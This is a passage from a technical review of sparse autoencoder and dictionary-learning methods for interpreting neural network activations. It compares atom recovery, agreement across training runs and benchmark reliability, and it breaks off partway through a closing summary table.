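ConSDL has no encoder. Each training step has three parts:

1. With the dictionary fixed, run about 30 steps of FISTA on each activation to find a non-negative code under an L1 penalty.
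2. Keep the same active atoms but drop the penalty, and adjust their coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. With the codes fixed, adjust the atoms and the offset, then scale the atoms back to unit length.

The second part, called refitting, undoes the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Shrinkage can damage the atoms as well as the codes. Suppose the atoms are correct and orthogonal, and the penalty has lowered every active coefficient by λ. The residual is then λ times the sum of the active atoms. A gradient step adds to each atom the average of this residual times the atom's own coefficient. Once the offset has absorbed the average residual, the step moves each atom towards atoms that are active alongside it more often than chance, and away from atoms that are active alongside it less often than chance. In this example, refitting would bring the residual to zero and stop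 the drift.

The third part minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on similar atoms. For each active atom, let s be its cosine similarity to the most similar other atom active on the same activation. If s exceeds a margin μ, the penalty adds (s − μ)², or in practice a version that grows faster as s approaches 1. The penalty does not apply to similarity between atoms that are never active together.

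### Sixteen tests with planted atoms

Choi and colleagues planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random atoms in 768 dimensions and drew a million activations for each test, with about 60 atoms active in each activation. They also varied how unequal the atoms' frequencies were. The r-th most frequent atom was active with probability proportional to r^(−β), where β ranged from 0 (all equal) to 1. Every method had as many latents as there were planted atoms. The table gives atom recovery, then coefficient recovery, for six of the 16 settings.

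| Planted atoms | β | ReLU | TopK | Matching pursuit | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.94 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
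| 12,288 | 1 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

The older methods work on small dictionaries whose atoms occur equally often, but fail abruptly as the dictionary grows. Matching pursuit goes from near-perfect recovery at 6,144 atoms to chance level at 9,216. This sensitivity to settings may explain why earlier studies, which each used only a few, disagreed about whether autoencoders recover planted atoms.

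Choi and colleagues conclude that recovery falls as dictionaries grow and as frequencies become more unequal. But with 12,288 atoms, TopK recovers more when frequencies are very unequal (0.36) than when they are equal (0.18), probably because it can still learn the common atoms.

ConSDL recovered planted atoms with about 60 active at a time, whereas the coherence guarantee covers at most 16 for a dictionary of 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions. Dense atoms didn't prevent recovery. At β = 1, 60 to 70 of the planted atoms are active on more than 10% of activations, and six are active on every activation. ConSDL still scored at least 0.92 on atom recovery, although its codes had more than twice as many active atoms as the data.

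### Better codes help only if the atoms are right

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, Choi and colleagues froze the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoders' codes with the result of 50 FISTA steps. These are the results for equal frequencies:

| Autoencoder | Atoms | Recovery of atoms | Coefficients, encoder | Coefficients, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
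| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the atoms are right, the search repairs most of the encoder's errors. When they are wrong, it has almost nothing to work with.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found the same limit by comparing true and learned dictionaries. They planted between 50 and 10,000 latents. When FISTA used the true dictionary, the correlation between its codes and the true ones was at least 0.95 at every size, so the activations contained enough information to find the right codes. With an autoencoder's dictionary, FISTA did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. The learned atoms had the right lengths but often the wrong directions, with average cosines to the true atoms between 0.33 and 0.93 depending on the type of autoencoder.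 The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders also activated about 90% of all latents at once, so their codes were not sparse.

These errors matter most for new combinations of concepts. In the training data, the first latent occurred with only half of the others, and in the test data it occurred with the other half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a classifier on the codes to detect a high value of the first latent. With codes from the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. With the autoencoders' codes, it was no more accurate than a classifier trained on the raw activations.

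Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries without an encoder, using DL-FISTA, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the atoms. DL-FISTA worked well up to about 500 latents, where its classifier reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for one trained on the raw activations. But at 10,000 latents, the correlation between its codes and the true ones fell to about 0.3. At 5,000, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was about 0.25, so removing the encoder was not enough to recover the true atoms.

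ConSDL succeeds at 12,288 atoms, while DL-FISTA, a very similar method, fails at 5,000. Choi and colleagues credit refitting and the similarity penalty, both of which DL-FISTA lacks. They tested this by removing each from ConSDL on two real models, with 12,288 atoms and a similar L0.

| Model | Version | Variance explained | Agreement of atoms | Near-duplicate atoms | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
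| Pythia-160M | Search only | 69% | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting | 92% | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting and penalty | 93% | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP | Search only | 87% | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0 |
| CLIP | With refitting | 92% | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0 |

On CLIP, the full method left one near-duplicate, and its atoms had an agreement of 0.78 across runs. In the Pythia runs, refitting prevented a collapse in which most atoms stopped being used. Without refitting, the method needed twice the L1 penalty to reach the same L0, because shrunken coefficients leave more error, which the method uses extra atoms to reduce.

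This makes the explanation plausible, but Choi and colleagues don't report the same comparison on planted atoms, where DL-FISTA's failure was measured. The amount of data may also matter. In a test with 100 latents, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples, or about 100 occurrences of each latent. In Choi and colleagues' largest equal-frequency test, each atom occurred almost 5,000 times. They also tried to include DL-FISTA in their comparison but could not get stable results.

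The method doesn't always collapse on a real model, either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran DL-FISTA with 16,384 atoms on Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. Since nobody knows Gemma's true atoms, these accuracies don't show that DL-FISTA found them.

### Agreement on real activations

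In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed between runs. The runs shared 30% of their latents. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones did.

Choi and colleagues measured agreement on four models with 768-dimensional activations: CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity for each model, and trained every method three times. The table gives averages over all 36 settings. An atom is "usable" if it is neither dead nor a near-duplicate of another atom.

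| Method | Agreement of atoms | Agreement of coefficients | Usable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

ConSDL's lead is small for atoms and large for coefficients. The coefficient agreement reported for iSAE, the signed autoencoder with an overlap penalty, may be too low. For one CLIP setting, the paper gives it as 0.37 in one table and 0.59 in another, while the other autoencoders' scores are the same in both. A signed latent can flip sign between runs, which would lower the score if the calculation doesn't correct for it.

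Atoms agree much less across runs when the dictionary is larger, which the averages don't show. On CLIP with about 32 active atoms, going from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms lowers agreement from 0.74 to 0.33 for ReLU, from 0.80 to 0.48 for TopK and from 0.85 to 0.64 for ConSDL. With planted dictionaries of the same sizes, ConSDL's runs agreed at 0.91 or better. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, have more unequal concept frequencies, or not be sparse sums at all.

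With 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M, ConSDL takes about 10 times as long as TopK to train per token and 22 times as long to compute a code.

ConSDL's larger dictionaries contain groups of similar atoms that recur between runs. In CLIP, a "golden retriever" atom from the small dictionary corresponds to six atoms in the large one, which respond to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Across the four models, 45–55% of the reproducible atoms in the small dictionary have at least two reproducible counterparts in the large one, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original.

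The six retriever atoms have cosines of 0.65–0.75 with the broad atom and about 0.5 with one another. These cosines are almost the same as in the earlier labrador and poodle example, where the sparsity penalty mixed the broad "dog" concept into the breed atoms.

Groups of coherent atoms that recur across runs are unlikely to be accidents of a single run, and they form even though ConSDL penalises similar atoms that are active together. But an L1 penalty would split a broad concept in much the same way every time, so the repetition doesn't show that the model itself stores the narrow concepts in similar directions.

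### Latents that don't come back

An average score can be the same whether all latents are somewhat unstable or a few are completely unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

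Most atoms reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average atom reappeared in about three-quarters of them. The matching method allows several atoms to match the same atom in another run, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches.

The unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They tend to respond to spelling more than meaning. A language model's descriptions of them contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents. Switching off stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

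Agreement depends heavily on the model and on the autoencoder. In TopK dictionaries, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in one large dictionary for Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, increasing the number of active latents k from 32 to 80 raised TopK's unstable share from 5% to 12%. A ReLU autoencoder with 62 active latents had 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with 64.

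Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents describe a part of activation space that every run finds but divides differently. They demonstrated this with 100 planted atoms in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The runs nearly always recovered the 80, but they recovered atoms from the plane only about a quarter of the time, even though they found much of the plane itself. As with the dense latents in Gemma, training identified the plane but not particular directions within it.

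The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example. The main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run also fit the unstable atoms of other runs well. But these atoms effectively span 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, or 59–65%, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. This effective dimension is calculated from how evenly the atoms' singular values are spread. Because the subspace is so large, two sets of atoms could share much of it just because GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than in others. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent.

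As training was extended from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. This would be expected if unstable latents hardly affect the reconstruction, because the loss would then barely constrain their directions. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the atoms have stopped changing.

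They also fitted autoencoders to a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable across runs, although a language model could still describe many of the latents well. Agreement between runs therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which the interpretability score fails to do. This is good evidence that the stable atoms reflect something GPT-2 learned.

### Other ways to make runs agree

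Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported that their archetypal autoencoders gave more consistent dictionaries on vision models. But Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text, and Choi and colleagues found no stable settings for their comparison.

The gain is also hard to interpret. If two runs build their atoms from the same cluster centres, some of their agreement comes from those centres. In the extreme case where each atom had to equal one centre, the dictionaries would agree perfectly even if the centres were not the model's concepts.

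Regularisation that restricts the solutions can raise agreement too, usually at a price. An L1 penalty on the codes did so for GPT-2 but lowered the variance explained. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss so that errors in low-variance directions count for more. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, their loss is

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

which is the ordinary squared error at α = 0. Increasing α reduced the number of unstable latents but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

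Pooling several runs avoided this trade-off. The method collected atoms from independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. But the further training also made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also requires training many autoencoders to produce one.

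### Can two runs agree on the wrong atoms?

With planted atoms, researchers can check whether agreement between runs predicts recovery. Choi and colleagues found that agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients across all methods and settings. They treat agreement as a useful measure when the truth is unknown, but not as proof of recovery.

Low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement because it sets a minimum error. If two runs' versions of an atom are separated by an angle θ, at least one of them is θ/2 or more away from the true atom. ReLU's score of 0.33 on CLIP corresponds to an angle of 71°. If two atoms at that angle represent the same true atom, at least one of them has a cosine of 0.82 or less with it.

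High agreement between runs does not guarantee high recovery of the planted atoms. With 6,144 planted atoms and β = 0.7, matching pursuit had the second-highest agreement of the seven methods, at 0.64, but the lowest recovery, at 0.25. If the errors in the two runs had been unrelated, atoms with a cosine of 0.25 to the truth would have had a cosine of only about 0.06 to each other. The dictionaries also contained almost 1,500 near-duplicates, and large groups of copies are easy to match across runs.

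This failure was visible in the coefficients, which agreed at only 0.10 across the matching-pursuit runs, so the matched atoms weren't being used in the same way. On the real models, matching pursuit again produces atoms that agree closely across runs, but the coefficients agree much less and many atoms are duplicates, so its score of 0.82 is weak evidence on its own.

Duplicates can also inflate agreement for a better method. On CLIP, atoms from ConSDL without its similarity penalty agreed at 0.85, but removing near-duplicates lowered this to 0.78, the same as the full method.

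Coefficients can also be similar across runs and still be wrong. With 3,072 planted atoms and equal frequencies, coefficients from different ReLU runs correlated at 0.97 with each other but only 0.83 with the true ones. The atoms were almost perfect, so most of the error came from the encoders, and encoders of the same form make similar errors. The correlation of 0.99 between agreement and recovery across settings doesn't show this gap, because it measures whether the two rise together, not whether they are equal.

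A cosine threshold can also miss real matches. Choi and colleagues describe a Pythia latent that responds to punctuation at the end of a sentence. Its atom had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with its partners in two other runs, although all three latents responded to the same kind of text. The threshold of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues used would reject the match at 0.65.

The planted tests are also a limited guide to real models because their activations are exact sums of independent concepts in random directions, so a correct dictionary always exists. If a real model represents the months as a circle, there may be no single correct set of atoms for them. Two runs could cover the circle with atoms at different points and disagree, even if both described it accurately. An initialisation or constraint that made both runs place atoms at the same points would raise their agreement without making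 either description more accurate.

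## What do the usual scores say about a fit?

Training a dictionary many times takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually judge a single fit by a few standard scores. Most of these scores can be high even when the atoms are wrong.

### What the scores measure

Variance explained is 1 − FVU, with

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. Directions along which the activations vary a lot count for more. L0 is more a setting than a result, but it affects the other scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests, therefore advise comparing autoencoders at several values of L0 between 20 and 200.

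*Loss recovered* measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If H is the model's normal prediction loss, H\* the loss with the reconstruction and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero, the score is

(H₀ − H\*)/(H₀ − H).

Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so H₀ is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

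*Automated interpretability* scores a language model's description of a latent by how well the description predicts which new passages activate the latent. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and a description covering every "stop" got a high score. If the passages that don't activate the latent come from random text, few of them contain "stop", so the mistake rarely affects the score.

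In *sparse probing*, researchers choose a concept in advance, such as the language of a text. They pick the k latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a linear classifier on them. The result depends only on the codes, so it can't directly show whether the atoms are wrong.

*Ablation damage* is the increase in the model's loss when researchers set one latent to zero in the reconstruction. They use it to rank latents by importance, assuming that removing a latent removes only what it stands for.

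### One direction can hide the error in all the others

Variance explained and ablation damage both become misleading when a single direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP layers produce them, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. In the middle layers of the ten language models tested, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

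Let w₁ be PC1's share. The squared errors along PC1 and outside it add up, so

FVU = w₁·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)·FVU_rest,

where each FVU on the right compares the error in one part with the variance in that part. The autoencoders reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible and leaves

FVU_rest/FVU ≈ 1/(1 − w₁).

This held to within 0.2% in every model measured. In Qwen-2.5-7B the factor is about 890, so the unexplained 0.037% of the total variance is 33% of the variance outside PC1. In the other models, at least 12% of the variance outside PC1 remained unexplained.

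How much this affects a published figure depends largely on how the researchers scaled the activations. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, the same dictionary has a ratio of about 1.03 on the unit-length activations used in training and 10.9 on raw activations. The median ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 for Qwen Scope, two other public collections, but Qwen Scope's median falls to about 1.03 when the longest 0.8% of activations are filtered out.

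Vision models can have the same problem. At one layer of DINOv2, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance among patches, and the FVU was 1.3% overall but 34% outside PC1. Adding register tokens to the model reduced PC1's share to about 4%. Fel and colleagues used a version with register tokens, so their figure of 88% is probably not inflated in this way.

An autoencoder can also rebuild a dominant direction in many ways. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector orthogonal to it. With the two atoms

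d₁ = (v + u)/√2, d₂ = (v − u)/√2,

any positive amount a of v equals (a/√2)d₁ + (a/√2)d₂, because the two u parts cancel. A single atom along v does the same job with a coefficient of a. TopK doesn't penalise the size of coefficients, so both solutions have the same loss as long as two atoms may be active. Another run may use a vector u′ that is orthogonal to both u and v, and its atoms then have a cosine of only 1/2 with those of the first run.

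An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the aligned atom, whose coefficient is a, because the coefficients of the pair add up to √2·a ≈ 1.41a. If each atom in the pair makes an angle θ with v, the sum is a/cos θ.

Such pairs also inflate ablation damage. Setting the coefficient of d₂ to zero leaves (a/2)(v + u), so the reconstruction loses half its v component and gains a u component absent from the activation. The error grows as the atoms become less aligned with v. At cos θ = 0.1, removing one atom causes a squared error of 25a², while removing both causes only a².

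To see whether this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents from several random starts. They counted an atom as shared if another run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The last column of the table shows the result when they removed the PC1 component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All atoms shared | Top 50 by ablation damage shared | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed |
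|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |

In the first four models, the latents that seemed most important were the least likely to recur in other runs. This was caused by about 1% of the atoms in each dictionary, which point partly along PC1 and almost never recur. In four models, removing only the part of their contribution outside PC1 did 88–100% of the damage done by removing all of it, as one would expect if most of the damage comes from disrupting a cancellation.

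The result also depends on the kind of ablation. When the researchers replaced each active coefficient in GPT-2 with another positive value from the same latent, 83% of the top 50 recurred even without removing PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did.

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. This supports the argument about two atoms, but the number of atoms partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 instead of one atom aligning with it fully. The argument covers an activation that contains only PC1. Real activations also contain other content, and in that case an L1 penalty favours atoms that mix the two, like those for dog breeds. The penalty made these mixtures recur across runs but did not separate their parts.

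Removing PC1 works better as a repair. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard autoencoders had atoms partly aligned with PC1. Autoencoders trained without PC1 could use those latents for other content, and their reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions up to 44% less than the standard ones did. But agreement over the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%, so PC1 explains why the top of the ranking is unstable but not why so many other atoms fail to recur. Sparse probing would not have revealed the problem, because removing PC1 changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

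### Dictionaries that learn very little

High scores are evidence of learning only if autoencoders that can't learn much score lower. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms stay at random directions and only the encoder learns.
- With a softly frozen decoder, every atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
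- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on average. For the frozen decoder, they drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations. For example, the editing test copies some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

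| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | Probing accuracy, 5 latents | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The softly frozen version also nearly equalled the trained one on automated interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90.

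No baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues does well on every score. They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders because they compare the trained version with the best baseline on each score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for targeted edits.

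The scores also look closer than they are because two of the scales effectively start at 0.5. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing score is the average of an edit's success and its lack of side effects, so an edit that changes nothing should also get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.51 on edits and the baselines scored 0.49–0.51. None could edit much there, so the comparison is uninformative.

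Soft freezing leaves atoms more room to learn than its name suggests. If r is an atom's random start and f is any direction orthogonal to it, the atom may become 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such atoms have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given concept, but they can still learn a good deal about it. Under a stricter limit, which keeps the atom's cosine with r at 0.95 or above, its cosine with f can reach only 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.69 under this limit, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

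The frozen decoder is a stricter test of the atoms. It did much worse than a trained decoder on reconstruction and edits, but came close on probing because its encoder was free to learn useful latents, whatever directions they write to. Good probing and interpretability scores therefore don't establish that the atoms are good. The experiment doesn't show that trained atoms are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

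Their test with known directions is better evidence that atoms can be wrong. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%, and all four found mainly the most frequent ones. Even when all 3,200 directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all the directions.

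Trained atoms can also have a much larger advantage over random ones in reconstruction. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder test to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that summarise satellite observations. With 16 active latents, trained atoms left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, while random atoms left 22%. On Tessera the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

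### Language models that learned nothing

Another kind of baseline trains the autoencoder as usual, but on activations from a language model with randomised weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They redrew the weights at random, either including or excluding the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder.

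In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped. They differed more in small models. In a control experiment, a trained model received a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent input. Interpretability then fell almost to chance, so the score does depend on regularities in the text.

A further measurement, the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens, separated trained models from random ones. This entropy is low if the latent responds to only one or two words. It increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A latent that fires on a single word gets a high interpretability score because it is easy to describe, but it may only repeat the input.

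Loss recovered can't be used to compare a trained model with a random one. The random model predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction, so it has no performance to recover.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Better reconstruction at a given L0 didn't reliably lead to better results on other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than the others but did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels, and their lead grew with dictionary size.

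Two of the tests measure whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept and nothing else. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It zeroes the latents most related to the unwanted concept and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents for one class and compares how much this degrades that class's classifier with how much it degrades the others.

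Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, later checked the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The spread in scores gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
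| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Targeted edits | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured a gap of 0.03 between trained and random atoms in one-latent probing with the five data sets. That gap would be within the noise for single runs. They averaged over three runs, which helps, but the larger version of the test would be a better way to tell whether the gap is real.

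A score can be repeatable without measuring how well the atoms match the true directions. To test this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and compared their scores with that match. Sparse probing ranked the autoencoders reasonably well, with correlations of up to 0.87. But probes using 16 latents were over 99% accurate on single concepts for almost every autoencoder, even though the atoms' average cosines with the true directions were only 0.56 to 0.79.

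SCR did worse, with a perfect dictionary (the true directions and codes) scoring below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When the test zeroed 500 latents, autoencoders with better atoms tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). On Gemma, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents both fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

The audit also compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores could separate the autoencoders. Four of those seven scores measured reconstruction, and the other three were sparse probing on the 113 data sets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and targeted edits. Many published improvements are about as small as the differences between these autoencoders, so with a single run, the best result on any of the other 27 scores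 may be due to chance. Reconstruction error separated the autoencoders most clearly, which may be one reason researchers rely on it despite its limits.

### What is in the error?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so its size doesn't fully describe it. They took public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted a linear map from activations x to their errors x − x̂. The map predicted about half of the error's variance on new tokens, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. A similar regression predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

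Missing atoms would make part of the error linearly predictable from the activation x. If a concept with direction f has no atom, the error contains the concept's coefficient times f, and the inner product of x with f estimates that coefficient. But dense variation that a sparse code drops is also linear in x, so predictable error doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary is too small.

The other half of the error, which neither the autoencoder nor the linear map captured, is harder to explain. In Gemma's middle layers, at a fixed L0, it made up about the same share of variance whatever the dictionary size. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than the others did theirs, and their latents were less interpretable. Yet this part harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so the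 model uses whatever it contains. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search reduced the unpredictable part only slightly. The amortisation gap is therefore not the main cause, but wrong atoms could still be.

Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fit better with a constant that remains however large the dictionary gets. Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has established where this constant comes from, and that the error mixes structure unsuited to a sparse dictionary with ordinary fitting errors. The constant therefore may not measure only the part of an activation that isn't a sparse sum. Concepts on curved manifolds don't by themselves require such a constant, since more atoms can approximate a curve ever more closely. Shi and colleagues also point out that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so the papers' figures may not be comparable.

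### Do active latents change as meaning changes?

If a code lists the concepts in an activation, adding a compatible concept should activate more latents and leave the others on. For example, describing a shovel as yellow should not turn off any latents that were active for the shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They added as many as five adjectives to sentences such as "This is a shovel" and compared the sets of latents active on the noun. Sufficiently wide autoencoders passed the corresponding test on artificial sums of known directions.

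On real models, the adjectives switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. For most of these, the encoder's input at the noun was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so nothing seems to have suppressed them. Feature absorption could explain some losses, if a latent for yellow shovels replaced the general shovel latent, but Matryoshka autoencoders, which should reduce absorption, behaved much like the others.

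The test is stricter than it looks. "Shovel" follows "a" in one sentence and "yellow" in the other, where it comes one word later, so latents that respond to the previous word or the position should change. The measure also counts a barely active latent as much as the strongest one, and weak latents are the easiest to lose. Weighting each latent by its coefficient would show how much of the code changed. TopK autoencoders can't pass at all, because every new active latent must displace another.

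Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets of active latents with human judgements. The overlap between two words' sets recovered categories such as birds no better than the cosine between their activations did. It was also almost unrelated to people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Interpretable latents therefore don't guarantee that the whole set resembles a person's list of properties.

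### Which scores bear on which claim?

No single score supports all three claims behind sparse coding, about reconstruction, interpretability and the model's own use of the directions.

| Claim | Relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of a few atoms reconstruct the activations | Variance explained at a given L0, in total and outside PC1 | Whether the atoms are the right ones |
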